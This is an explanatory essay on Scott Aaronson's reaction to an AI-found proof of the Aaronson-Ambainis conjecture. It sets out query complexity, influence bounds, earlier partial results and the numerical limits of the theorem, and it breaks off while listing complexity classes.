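# Scott Aaronson's response to the AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

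## The question that Aaronson and Ambainis asked

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a statement in pure mathematics about polynomials. Computer scientists care about it because it implies that quantum computers have no enormous advantage over ordinary ones on yes-or-no questions about random data. Scott Aaronson, then at MIT, and Andris Ambainis, of the University of Latvia, posed it in the late 2000s. It stayed open until 6 November 2026, when the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had found a proof.

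In a blog post of 8 November, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) explained the result and rejected a claim on Twitter that it had killed "quantum supremacy", meaning a quantum computer doing something that no classical computer can feasibly do. Whether he was right depends on the details of the conjecture, especially which resources it counts and which inputs it covers.

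### Counting queries

No one knows how to prove that a quantum computer can factor numbers faster than every possible classical program, including ones nobody has thought of. Such a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem. So theorists often use a model that is easier to analyze, in which the input is a long string of bits, x₁ to x_N, inside a black box, and they count only how many times an algorithm looks into the box. Each look is called a query, and the number of queries the best algorithm needs is the problem's query complexity.

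A classical query reads one bit, while a quantum query can act on many positions in superposition, with a number called an amplitude attached to each. But a quantum algorithm must end in a measurement, which yields a single outcome with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude. The algorithm has an advantage over a classical one only if the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up.

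In *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?*, a survey for general scientists, Aaronson (2022) admits that people use this model because they can do the calculation in it. The model resembles real life only where someone can run the black box but can't exploit its inner workings. Still, it has been a good guide. For example, Peter Shor got the idea for his factoring algorithm from a black-box algorithm by Daniel Simon.

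A standard example is the question of whether a string of N bits contains a 1. A classical algorithm has to read essentially the whole string. Lov Grover's quantum algorithm needs about √N queries, or roughly a thousand for a million bits. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better. For some other questions, such as whether the number of 1s is odd, a quantum computer reduces the number of queries by at most a constant factor.

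Aaronson and Ambainis asked only about decision problems, which have yes-or-no answers, such as "Is there a 1?" A search problem asks for an object, such as a position that holds a 1. The distinction hardly matters in Grover's case, but it matters a great deal on random data, where Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem with an exponential quantum speedup in 2022.

### Why Shor's algorithm needs a repeating input

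Shor's 1994 algorithm factors a number by finding how often a certain sequence repeats. To factor 15, for instance, it can use the remainders when powers of 2 are divided by 15, which are 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on. The sequence repeats every four steps. The number halfway through the period is 4, and its two neighbours, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. The same method works in principle for a number hundreds of digits long, but the period is far too long to find by computing the sequence term by term until it repeats.

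The quantum computer queries all positions in superposition and then applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes amplitudes reinforce one another at values that reveal the period and cancel elsewhere. It needs exponentially fewer queries than a classical computer. In *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups*, Aaronson and Ambainis (2009) cite black-box problems built on Simon's and Shor's algorithms where a quantum computer needs only slightly more than log N queries and a classical computer needs at least about √N.

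All of this fails if the sequence does not repeat. Computer scientists call the guarantee that it repeats a promise, and they call such inputs structured. Very few strings satisfy this promise. If a string of 1,000 bits repeats every 100 places, its first 100 bits determine all the others, so only one string in 2⁹⁰⁰ has the property, and a string of coin flips will never have it in practice.

At the opposite extreme, the algorithm gets no promise and must work on every possible string. In 1998 Robert Beals and four colleagues proved that the classical query complexity is then at most about the sixth power of the quantum one, and later work lowered the exponent to four. Theorists call such a gap polynomial because it grows no faster than a fixed power, whereas the exponential gap in Shor's case is superpolynomial, meaning that it outgrows every fixed power.

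That left open the intermediate case, where the promise is mild and holds for, say, half of all strings. Could a quantum computer still achieve a superpolynomial speedup?

When the question is put this simply, the answer is yes, and Aaronson and Ambainis gave the counterexample. Call a string special if it has the hidden pattern from Simon's problem. The algorithm must output yes on special strings and no on strings that differ from every special string in at least a tenth of their positions. Almost all strings are in the second group, so the promise excludes only a small fraction of strings, yet a quantum algorithm needs exponentially fewer queries than a classical one. But this example is a cheat, because a program that always outputs no, without making any queries, is right on nearly every input.

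So they required the classical algorithm to do well only on most inputs. A quantum algorithm that makes T queries outputs yes on each input with some probability, called its acceptance probability. They asked whether, for every such algorithm, a classical algorithm can estimate this probability to within a small error ε, on all but a small fraction δ of inputs, with a number of queries that grows only like a fixed power of T, 1/ε and 1/δ. Succeeding on most inputs means succeeding with high probability on an input of independent random bits. If the input is exponentially long and can be read only through queries, it is a random oracle.

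In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) use "the simulation conjecture" to mean that the answer to this question is yes. It is older than the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and Aaronson and Ambainis reduced it to a problem with no quantum mechanics in it.

### From queries to polynomials

Beals and colleagues had already taken the first step in *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials*. They showed that the acceptance probability of any algorithm with T quantum queries is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term.

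Before the first query, the amplitudes are fixed numbers, the same for every input. A query multiplies the amplitude at position i by 1 − 2xᵢ, which flips its sign if xᵢ is 1 and raises its degree by at most one. Between queries, the algorithm only adds amplitudes together with fixed weights, which doesn't raise the degree. After T queries, each amplitude is therefore a polynomial of degree at most T. The probability of a yes is a sum of squared amplitudes, so it is a polynomial of degree at most 2T.

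Aaronson and Ambainis then set aside the quantum algorithm and kept only two facts about the polynomial, that its degree is low and that its value lies between 0 and 1 on every input string, as a probability must. They needed two measures of such a polynomial. Its variance is the average, over all inputs, of the squared difference between its value and its mean. The influence of a bit is the average, over all inputs, of the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips.

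The conjecture is that if a polynomial p has degree d and values between 0 and 1, then some bit i satisfies

Infᵢ(p) ≥ (Var(p)/d)^C,

up to a constant factor, where C is a fixed number that works for all such polynomials. The length of the string appears nowhere. Among a trillion bits there must still be one that matters noticeably, provided that the polynomial varies noticeably and its degree is small.

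Physical Superintelligence illustrated the definitions with a polynomial on four bits:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The polynomial f has degree 2, because of the term x₁x₂, and its values run from 0.1 to 0.9. Flipping bit 4 always changes f by 0.5, so bit 4 has influence 0.5², or 0.25. Flipping bit 3 always changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping bit 1 changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which happens on half the inputs, so its influence is half of 0.2², or 0.02. Bit 2 has the same influence by symmetry. The three terms with variables share no bits, so their variances add: 0.0625 from x₄, 0.0075 from x₁x₂ and 0.0025 from x₃, for a total of 0.0725. Bit 4 accounts for most of the variation, so one would want to read it first.

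With four bits, it is no surprise that one of them stands out. But with very long strings, a polynomial might spread its dependence so thinly that no single bit has much influence. Some familiar functions do spread it thinly, yet they are not counterexamples. The average of n bits gives each bit an influence of only 1/n², but its variance is also tiny, 1/(4n), so a small influence is enough to satisfy the conjecture. Multiplying that average by √n raises the variance to 1/4 while each influence is still only 1/n, but the values then run up to √n, and a probability cannot exceed 1. The majority vote of n bits (for odd n) stays between 0 and 1 and has variance 1/4, and each bit's influence shrinks like 1/√n. However, its degree grows roughly in proportion to n. Each of these functions breaks one of the conditions or satisfies the conclusion, and the conjecture is that every function does one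 or the other.

### How a classical computer would imitate the quantum one

Aaronson and Ambainis had a simple classical algorithm that works if the conjecture is true. It starts with the polynomial p that gives the quantum algorithm's acceptance probability. If the variance of p is below a small threshold, p is nearly constant, so the classical algorithm outputs the mean and stops. Otherwise, it queries a bit of high influence, substitutes the answer into p, and repeats the process with the resulting smaller polynomial.

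On the four-bit example, the algorithm would query bit 4 first. If the answer is 1, the polynomial becomes 0.6 + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, which has mean 0.7 and variance 0.01. Guessing 0.7 after this one query therefore gives a typical error of about 0.1. If that is not good enough, the algorithm queries bit 1 next. The variance drops to 0.0025 if x₁ is 0, but rises to 0.0125 if x₁ is 1, because bit 2 then affects the value on every input instead of only half of them.

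Because the variance doesn't have to fall at every step, the proof that the procedure stops soon needs a steadier measure of progress. Aaronson and Ambainis used the total influence, which is the sum of the influences of all the bits. It is at most d for a polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1, so here it is at most 2T. Each query lowers it, on average over the two possible answers, by exactly the influence of the bit the algorithm reads. In the example, the total influence starts at 0.30 and falls to 0.05 after the algorithm reads bit 4. Reading bit 1 next leaves it at either 0.01 or 0.05, for an average of 0.03, and this drop of 0.02 equals the influence of bit 1.

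While the variance stays above the threshold, the conjecture guarantees a bit whose influence is at least w, where w is a fixed power of ε²δ/T, up to constant factors. The budget of 2T shrinks by at least w per query, so it lasts for at most 2T/w queries on average, which is polynomial in T, 1/ε and 1/δ. The procedure can still run far longer than average on some inputs, and the final mean can be off by more than ε on others. Aaronson and Ambainis set the threshold and the cut-off so that each failure affects at most a fraction δ/2 of inputs.

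The words "a fixed power" are essential because, without them, influences could be exponentially small in d. In that case w would be too, and the same argument would give only an exponential bound.

The procedure makes few queries, but writing down the polynomial and searching it for an influential bit could take exponentially long, so it isn't a practical way to replace a quantum computer with a classical one. In an earlier blog post, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson presented the method for someone who "only cared about query complexity, not computation time".

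The conjecture may also have been stronger than the quantum question required. Acceptance probabilities of quantum algorithms are a special kind of polynomial, and Aaronson and Ambainis pointed out that one might settle the quantum question by using their special properties. The conjecture is needed, however, if one wants a classical algorithm for every low-degree polynomial with values between 0 and 1. Bhattacharya (2024) notes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture Is True for Random Restrictions* that the two are equivalent.

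### How old the problem is

Accounts of the proof give different ages for the problem, and most of them are defensible. The question about quantum algorithms dates from about 1999. Aaronson remembers it as one of the first things he worked on in quantum computing, after Lance Fortnow and John Rogers had raised a version of it. He came up with the statement about polynomials around 2008 and lectured on it that year at the Banff research station in Canada. His preprint with Ambainis appeared in November 2009, a conference version in 2011, and the journal version, *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups*, in August 2014.

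Physical Superintelligence (PSI) and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), date the conjecture to 2008, which makes it 18 years old. In the November 2026 post, Aaronson gave the year as 2009. The headline of Antipov's Russian account, *20 лет без ответа, 3 дня работы ИИ* (2026), gives 20 years, but the summary beneath it gives 2008, so the 20 is presumably rounded. "Decades-old", which Blanc and colleagues used in a comment to PSI, fits the 1999 question better than the polynomial conjecture.

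The first version of the paper measured influence by the absolute change in the polynomial, without squaring it. Artūrs Bačkurs found an error in the argument connecting this version of the conjecture to quantum algorithms, and Aaronson and Ambainis fixed it by switching to squares. They also proved the two forms of the conjecture equivalent, so the unsquared form in Aaronson's 2019 post is the same problem. Bhattacharya's definition has an extra factor of 1/4, which doesn't affect the conjecture either.

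### Partial results before November 2026

When they posed the conjecture, Aaronson and Ambainis wrote that all the Fourier analysts they had asked were confident it was true. Two existing theorems also supported it. In 2005 Ryan O'Donnell, Michael Saks, Oded Schramm and Rocco Servedio had shown that a function with only the values 0 and 1 has an influential bit if a classical algorithm can compute it with few queries. Combined with older results on degree, this proves the conjecture for polynomials that take only those two values. That doesn't cover the quantum case, because a quantum algorithm's acceptance probability can be any number from 0 to 1.

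The other theorem, from 2006, covers every polynomial in question, but its bound is too weak. Irit Dinur, Ehud Friedgut, Guy Kindler and O'Donnell proved that a polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 is close to one that depends on a number of bits at most exponential in d. Some bit must then have influence of at least Var(p)³ divided by an exponential in d. A classical computer can therefore simulate a T-query quantum algorithm on most inputs with a number of queries exponential in T. This result is still useful, because the gap can be far wider than exponential when there is a strict promise about the input. For example, Aaronson's Forrelation problem, which is to decide whether one function is close to the Fourier transform of another, takes a single quantum query, while the number of classical queries needed grows without limit as the input gets longer.

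Two other groups rederived the general bound, in 2016 and 2019, without improving it. In *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) attribute the lack of progress to the hypercontractive inequality, which all these proofs use and in which an exponential dependence on the degree is unavoidable. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a full proof in *Quantum speedups need structure* (2019) but withdrew it within weeks.

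Others worked on special cases. In 2012, Ashley Montanaro proved the conjecture for a class of polynomials whose Fourier coefficients all have the same size. In 2022, Nikhil Bansal, Makrand Sinha and Ronald de Wolf proved it for a class that includes the acceptance probabilities of algorithms for generalised Forrelation. Bhattacharya showed that if an arbitrary polynomial's variance is not too low, fixing most of its bits at random leaves a polynomial that has an influential bit a reasonable share of the time. None of these results proved the general case. In 2023, Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang introduced a new approach using "fractional certificates", which assign weights to the bits of an input according to how much they pin down the function's value there. PSI's proof builds on their ideas.

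In August 2026, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, then all at Stanford, made the last big advance before the proof. They followed an old suggestion to work with the quantum algorithm directly. Instead of influences, they tracked how much of the algorithm's querying goes to each bit. They also classified algorithms by their number of rounds, where an algorithm can make many queries at once in a round but can't use the answers until the next. They showed that for any fixed number of rounds, a classical algorithm can imitate the quantum one on most inputs with polynomially many queries. Qipeng Liu and Saachi Mutreja independently proved this for a single round, and for somewhat more than that.

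Even the single-round case had been open until then, although the quantum algorithms for period-finding, Simon's problem and Forrelation all make their queries in one round. The new bound improved on the exponential bound from 2006 for algorithms with up to about √T rounds. For algorithms with more rounds, the 2006 bound was still the best known.

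## What Aaronson wrote, and his summary for lay readers

Physical Superintelligence (PSI) told Aaronson about the proof in confidence several weeks before the public knew of it, and he kept the secret. He also referred the company to Blanc, Docter, Strassle and Tan, and PSI thanks him for this in the paper. The four were already reading the proof when PSI announced it on Friday, 6 November, and Aaronson published his post that Sunday.

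Aaronson's post at first had no summary for lay readers. After a remark about how fast AI was solving old problems, he defined the conjecture in terms of polynomials, variance and influence. A reader who came from Twitter to find out whether quantum computing was finished had to read that, and his reasons for believing the proof, before reaching the answer. He later added four bullet points at the top, labelled the "For Dummies" version, with an apology for not including them earlier. He probably did this on 9 November, since the page's metadata show an edit about 18 hours after publication.

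Aaronson tells lay readers that an AI solved a big open problem about quantum computing. He says the result doesn't kill quantum supremacy or change how people build quantum computers, but does rule out a kind of speedup that most experts already didn't believe in. He adds that his prediction was right, so people should listen to him more.

The jokes have a strong argument behind them. In 2009, Aaronson and Ambainis called the need for structure "perhaps the central lesson" of fifteen years of research on quantum algorithms. They used it to explain why the field's greatest successes were in breaking codes based on number theory, where repeating sequences occur naturally. If researchers had already stopped looking for huge speedups on patternless data, a theorem that such speedups don't exist for yes-or-no questions rules out nothing they were still pursuing.

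Aaronson has more often corrected people who expect too much of quantum computers. In his blog's masthead, he warns that they won't solve hard problems instantly "by just trying all solutions in parallel". A quantum computer can hold all 2ⁿ candidate solutions in superposition, but simply measuring them gives one at random, which is no better than guessing. Grover's algorithm reduces the work to about 2^(n/2) steps, but for n = 200 that is still 2¹⁰⁰. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) surveyed proposals for solving a class of hard problems using methods that ranged from soap bubbles to time travel. He didn't believe that any of them, including quantum computing, would work efficiently.

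The new theorem is consistent with the masthead's claim but doesn't prove it, because the theorem is about typical strings and hard search problems have few solutions. In a string of coin flips, about half the bits are 1, so the question "Is there a 1?" is trivial. The hard case is a string that has either a single 1 or none, and the relevant limit there is the older one Bennett and colleagues proved for Grover's problem.

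### The problem that the AI solved

Aaronson's first point rests on a theorem about polynomials. Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with the exponent C = 7. The theorem itself doesn't involve quantum mechanics, and a statement about quantum computers follows only when it is combined with older arguments by Beals and colleagues and by Aaronson and Ambainis. According to Aaronson, some of the people who worked on the conjecture barely cared about the quantum side and just wanted to solve the problem about polynomials.

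"An AI" is also shorthand for many instances of an Anthropic model working inside PSI's research harness, the software that gave them tasks and passed messages between them.

Later in the post, Aaronson was more specific about what he meant by "big". He described the conjecture as one of the last open problems in quantum query complexity that everyone seemed to agree was centrally important. Query complexity is only one branch of the theory of quantum computing.

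### Supremacy and hardware

The second point is correct, and the part about hardware is easy to check. The query model assumes a perfect quantum computer, with unlimited qubits, no errors, and unlimited computation between queries. The theorem limits even this ideal machine, so it applies equally to every real one and doesn't help an engineer choose between superconducting circuits and trapped ions.

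Aaronson wrote the part about quantum supremacy to rebut a Twitter post by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. In a single line he could only deny the claim, but he explained further down that the theorem does rule out one kind of quantum supremacy. Because of the theorem, people who design quantum algorithms also now know of one more place where it's pointless to look for an exponential speedup.

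### Yes-or-no properties of random bits

The third point contains nearly all the mathematics. Aaronson describes the excluded speedups as cases where a quantum computer would be "superpolynomially faster" than a classical one at working out "a yes-or-no property of exponentially many *random* bits".

A yes-or-no property of the string is one that a single bit can describe. The restriction to such properties can look like a technicality, because a computer's output is a series of bits and one could ask about each bit separately. For example, if a quantum algorithm finds a string that passes some test, the theorem applies to the question "Is the first bit of the string it finds a 1?" For most inputs, a classical computer can estimate how often the answer is yes.

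But if a great many strings pass the test, the quantum algorithm may find a different one each time, and each bit may come out as 1 in half the runs. Knowing these probabilities doesn't help anyone find a string that passes. Yamakawa and Zhandry's search problem shows that this can happen. Blanc and colleagues point out that the analogue of the simulation conjecture for search problems is therefore false, even for random inputs.

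"Exponentially many" here means that if an algorithm names a position in the string with n bits, the string can have 2ⁿ positions. For n = 100 that is about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to read in practice. An efficient algorithm can make only a number of queries that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The theorem holds for strings of any length, but it is less interesting for short ones because a classical computer can read them in full.

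"Random" means that the classical algorithm may fail on a small fraction of strings. Physical Superintelligence combined the new theorem with earlier work by Girish, Mittal, Nehoran and Raz to extend the simulation from fair coin flips to bits that are 1 with any fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1, such as 10 percent.

More importantly, the word leaves out problems with a mild promise, and the theorem applies to those too. Four days after the announcement, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, proved an equivalent version about yes-or-no problems defined only for a fraction δ of all strings. If a quantum algorithm solves such a problem with Q queries, a classical one can solve it for all but a fraction ε of those strings with a number of queries at most proportional to Q⁶/(εδ)². A promise that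 holds for one string in a thousand therefore can't give a superpolynomial speedup, except on a small share of the strings that satisfy it.

The same formula shows why the result doesn't contradict the quantum speedup of Shor's algorithm. In the earlier example of a 1,000-bit string that repeats every 100 places, δ is 1/2⁹⁰⁰, so the formula allows the classical algorithm more than 2¹⁸⁰⁰ queries. This limit has no effect, because the string has only 1,000 bits.

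### Faster in what sense?

The word "superpolynomially" means that the theorem allows smaller savings. For example, it does not rule out a quantum algorithm that needs only the square root or cube root of the classical number of queries on random data.

The bigger problem for a lay reader is that "faster" suggests time. The theorem is only about the number of queries, and if one counts time instead, the statement in the summary is almost certainly false. For example, one yes-or-no property of the random string is whether the number written in its first 2,000 bits has an even number of prime factors. A classical computer can easily read those bits, but no one knows how to answer the question without factoring the number, and no known classical program could finish doing that for most random numbers of this size. A large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm, saving an astronomical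 amount of time but at most a constant factor in queries.

The distinction also explains an apparent contradiction between Aaronson and the experts he recommended. In 1998, Fortnow and Rogers asked whether quantum computers can solve yes-or-no problems that classical computers can't when both have access to a random oracle and are compared by running time. Aaronson wrote that the conjecture would "finally answer" their question. Two days later, Blanc and colleagues described the question as open, even though they had the proof.

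The answer to Fortnow and Rogers's question, taken literally, is yes if factoring is as hard as almost everyone thinks, because the quantum computer can ignore the oracle and factor numbers. But nobody can prove that factoring is hard. A random oracle looked like a way around the lack of a proof, since it is often much easier to prove that a problem needs many queries than that it needs a lot of time.

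The theorem closes off most of that route. Aaronson and Ambainis had shown that, if their conjecture was true, a classical computer could do the simulation quickly as well as with few queries, as long as it could efficiently count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The slow part of the simulation is computing averages over exponentially many strings, which such a computer could do quickly. A proof that quantum computers beat classical ones on most inputs with a random oracle would therefore also prove that efficient counting is impossible, which nobody knows how to do.

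In their August paper, Blanc and colleagues strengthened this. Given the conjecture, a proof of quantum advantage with a random oracle would also show that quantum computers are more powerful than classical ones without an oracle, at least on promise problems. It was already known that an advantage without an oracle implies one with a random oracle, so the two questions are now nearly equivalent. Fortnow and Rogers asked whether the advantage with a random oracle exists. That is still unproved, so it is more accurate to call their question open. Aaronson could reasonably call this work an answer, though, because it explains why nobody had found a proof.

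### Did most experts expect it?

Nobody seems to have taken a poll. The most direct evidence is Aaronson and Ambainis's remark that all the Fourier analysts they asked were confident. They didn't say how many they asked, and their question was about polynomials, not quantum speedups.

Researchers' choice of work is better evidence of what they believed, because people don't usually spend months or years trying to prove something they think is false. For more than fifteen years the published results were proofs of special cases, weaker bounds that held in general, and plans for a full proof. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder had spent the four months before PSI's announcement trying to prove the conjecture with ChatGPT's help. They had ideas similar to those in their eventual short proof but were missing one inequality, which they then took from PSI's paper.

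Aaronson's record is also consistent. Blanc and colleagues trace the simulation conjecture in print to his work from 2005 and 2008, but he and Ambainis later attributed it to folklore, so the prediction in his fourth point was not his alone. The statement about polynomials was new. In 2019, Aaronson wrote that he expected Keller and Klein's proof to hold up. It did not, although he was right about the conjecture.

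Experts' intuitions about the details were less reliable. In 2023, Lovett and Zhang conjectured another inequality as a route to proving the conjecture. Physical Superintelligence followed part of their plan but showed that this inequality is false as stated. Yamakawa and Zhandry's search problem had also shown by 2022 that it was wrong to conclude from the lesson of 2009 that no huge speedup of any kind was possible on random data.

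The phrase "most of us didn't believe would exist anyway" fairly describes specialists in this area, as long as it refers to yes-or-no questions. But they didn't know, and Physical Superintelligence correctly wrote in its announcement that it was "unknown" whether quantum computers could be exponentially faster on random inputs.

### How important is a result that everyone expected?

Physical Superintelligence (PSI) and Aaronson gave very different impressions of the theorem's importance. PSI called it the answer to "one of the most fundamental questions in quantum computing" in its announcement, while a reader of Aaronson's summary could conclude that the AI had confirmed something everyone took for granted.

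PSI's phrase fits a broader question better than it fits the theorem. In *Quantum speedups need structure*, Keller and Klein had written that how much quantum algorithms can outperform classical ones is a main open question in quantum computing, and they presented the simulation conjecture as one possible way to make part of that question precise. Aaronson and Ambainis gave another in the paper where they posed their conjecture. They considered problems whose answer stays the same when one shuffles the positions in the input and renames the values, such as deciding whether every number in a list appears once or every number appears twice. They proved that the classical number of queries for any such problem is at most about the seventh power of the quantum number. That theorem was also about the need for structure, and it didn't settle the broader question either. Further down its page, PSI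 more modestly said that researchers had counted the conjecture among the central open problems of quantum complexity theory, which is close to what Aaronson wrote in the body of his post.

Aaronson's summary errs in the other direction, because an expected result can still be very hard to prove and worth proving. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), his October post on a large release of proofs by OpenAI, listed a theorem that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory. He wrote that its truth was never in serious doubt, yet a whole community of researchers had worked on proving it.

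The same release showed that a quantum computer with a suitable oracle can efficiently carry out any quantum operation, settling a problem that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. Aaronson called the result "the opposite of what most of us expected".

On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows essentially like n^(9/4). Aaronson (2026) recalled in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that over the decades he had often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2. The Fourier analysts' confidence before 6 November was the same kind of evidence.

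The proof also changed the standing of the paper where the conjecture first appeared. In 2019 Aaronson had called the part about polynomials the "weaker and less satisfying" half of that paper. The paper's reviewers had pointed out that this half only replaced one unsolved problem with another. The proof solves both problems.

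## What the theorem rules out, in numbers

Aaronson and Ambainis had asked only for some fixed power, but Physical Superintelligence proved a bound with explicit numbers. Suppose a polynomial p has degree at most d, takes values between 0 and 1 on every string of bits, and has variance v greater than 0. Then some bit i satisfies

Infᵢ(p) ≥ 0.0025 · v^(5/2)/d⁶.

The exact constant is 8√15/(125π⁴). Aaronson writes in his post that some variable has influence at least "~1/d⁶", treating the variance as a constant.

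This bound implies the weaker bound (v/d)⁷, which has the form that Aaronson and Ambainis proposed. The variance of such a polynomial is at most 1/4, so v^(5/2)/d⁶ is at least 128 times (v/d)⁶. The seventh factor of v/d is also at most 1/4, which is small enough to absorb the constant.

The four-bit polynomial from earlier has variance 0.0725 and degree 2, so the weaker form guarantees a bit with influence of at least 0.03625⁷, or about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. The sharper form guarantees about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The largest influence is 0.25, which is three billion times the weaker bound and four million times the sharper one.

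Some gap is natural, because the guarantee has to hold for every polynomial with the same degree and variance, including those on a trillion bits. But much of the gap arises because the guarantee is weaker than it could be. For polynomials of degree 1, Physical Superintelligence also gives a short argument that some bit has influence of at least 16v². The average of n bits meets this bound exactly, so it can't be improved. For the average of four bits, 16v² is 0.0625, which is the actual influence of each bit, while the general theorem guarantees only 0.0000025.

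### From influence to a number of queries

In the classical simulation, ε is the error allowed in the estimated acceptance probability, and δ is the share of strings on which the error may be larger. If both are 0.1, the estimate must be within 0.1 of the true probability on at least 90 percent of strings.

The simulation stops querying once the variance of the remaining polynomial is at most ε²δ/2. By Chebyshev's inequality, the polynomial then differs from its mean by more than ε on at most a δ/2 fraction of strings, so the mean is a good enough answer.

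Until then, the variance is above ε²δ/2 and the degree is at most 2T, where T is the number of quantum queries. Dividing one by the other gives ε²δ/(4T), so the theorem guarantees a bit with influence of more than

w = (ε²δ/(4T))⁷.

The earlier argument about total influence then gives at most 2T/w queries on average. If the simulation gives up after 2/δ times this average, it gives up on at most a share δ/2 of strings. The limit is therefore 4T/(δw), which works out to

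(4T)⁸ ε⁻¹⁴ δ⁻⁸.

For a quantum algorithm that makes 10 queries, with ε and δ both 0.1, the simulation stops at a variance of 0.0005 and w is about 6 × 10⁻³³. The limit is 40⁸ × 10¹⁴ × 10⁸, or about 6.6 × 10³⁴ classical queries.

A classical algorithm can always read the whole string, so this limit is informative only for strings longer than 6.6 × 10³⁴ bits. Nobody could store such a string, but a program can take its place by computing each bit on request. The program's input is the position of the bit, which takes 116 bits to specify in a string this long, and cryptographers routinely use functions with 256-bit inputs.

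The sharper form of the theorem gives a much lower limit, about 570,000 · T⁷/(ε⁵δ^(7/2)). The table compares both limits with the older exponential bound, in the version Defant, Mastyło and Pérez published in 2019. All figures are for ε = δ = 0.1.

| Guaranteed influence | Limit for 10 quantum queries | Limit for 20 quantum queries |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially small in d (2019) | 9 × 10⁴⁷ | 2 × 10⁸⁴ |
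| (v/d)⁷ | 6.6 × 10³⁴ | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| 0.0025 · v^(5/2)/d⁶ | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 2.3 × 10²³ |

Doubling the number of quantum queries multiplies the old limit by more than 10³⁶ and the new ones by 256 and 128. The theorem's contribution is this slower growth. Suppose a quantum algorithm makes n queries to a string of 2ⁿ bits. The weaker new limit exceeds the string's length when n is below 147, so it rules nothing out in that range. At n = 300, the limit is about 4 × 10⁴⁶, while the string has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ bits.

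### The speedups that remain possible

A limit that grows like T⁷ leaves room for large quantum savings, and some savings on random data exist. For example, suppose a string of coin flips is divided into 2²⁰ blocks of 20 bits, and the task is to decide whether any block is all 1s. The answer is yes for about 63 percent of strings. To do much better than always guessing yes, a classical algorithm has to examine a large share of the roughly one million blocks. Grover's algorithm can search them in about a thousand steps, each of which takes a few dozen queries. With more and longer blocks, the number of quantum queries stays close to the square root of the number of classical queries.

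The same example limits how far anyone can improve the theorem. If there are m blocks, each with log₂ m bits, flipping a single bit changes the answer on at most about 2/m of all strings. The quantum algorithm needs only about √m queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, so its acceptance probability is a polynomial of degree d, where d is about √m, and no influence is much larger than 1/m, or about 1/d². The exponent of d in the theorem, now 6, therefore can't go below 2.

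The exponent of the variance can't go below 2 either, as the average of n bits shows. It is now 5/2, and Physical Superintelligence writes that it doesn't know the best exponent for the variance or the degree. It has an inequality for functions that take only the values 0 and 1. If a version of that inequality held for all real-valued functions, the exponents would fall to 2 for the variance and 4 for the degree.

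The first complete proof that the company's system found had an exponent of 22 instead of the 7 in (v/d)⁷. In the example with 10 quantum queries, that would have allowed 7 × 10¹⁰³ classical queries. The system later lowered the exponent to 11 and then to 7.

For problems with a definite yes-or-no answer, the limit of Q⁶/(εδ)² from Huffstutler and colleagues is already much better. Their δ is the share of all strings for which the problem is defined, rather than a tolerance, and their ε is the share of those strings on which the classical algorithm may answer wrongly.

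If a quantum computer uses 10 queries to solve a problem defined for half of all strings, and the classical algorithm may be wrong on a tenth of that half, their formula gives 4 × 10⁸ queries, times a constant they don't work out. The formula (4T)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ also applies to this problem, but it gives about 1.7 × 10³⁷ queries with an error of 0.1 in the probability and 5 percent of all strings excepted. If the problem is defined for every string, the older fourth-power theorem is better than either formula and has no exceptions.

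The company's result still covers more, because it applies to quantum algorithms that output yes about half the time on many strings and so don't solve any yes-or-no problem on those strings. It is also the stronger theorem about polynomials, since Huffstutler and colleagues get an influence of only about v¹²/d¹².

All these figures assume fair coin flips. In *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), Girish, Mittal, Nehoran and Raz showed that the conjecture is equivalent to versions for other kinds of random string, such as a random choice among all strings in which exactly 30 percent of the bits are 1. Each bit can also have its own probability of being 1, as long as all the probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. This condition excludes the hard case for Grover's algorithm, a very long string with a single 1.

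### Why few queries can take a long time

The query model counts only the bits the simulation reads, not the work of choosing which bit to read next, and this work can be enormous. In the example with 10 quantum queries, the acceptance probability is a polynomial of degree up to 20. If the string has 10³⁵ bits, such a polynomial can have about 10⁶⁸¹ terms. Its variance and influences are averages over all 2 to the power 10³⁵ possible strings. So the theorem's limit of 6.6 × 10³⁴ queries doesn't give a limit on the number of computational steps.

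### The question from 1998

Complexity theorists compare running times by sorting problems into classes. These are the ones needed here:

- **P** contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.
- **BPP** is the same, except that the computer may flip coins and has to be right with probability at least 2/3 on every input.
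- **BQP** is the version of BPP for quantum computers.
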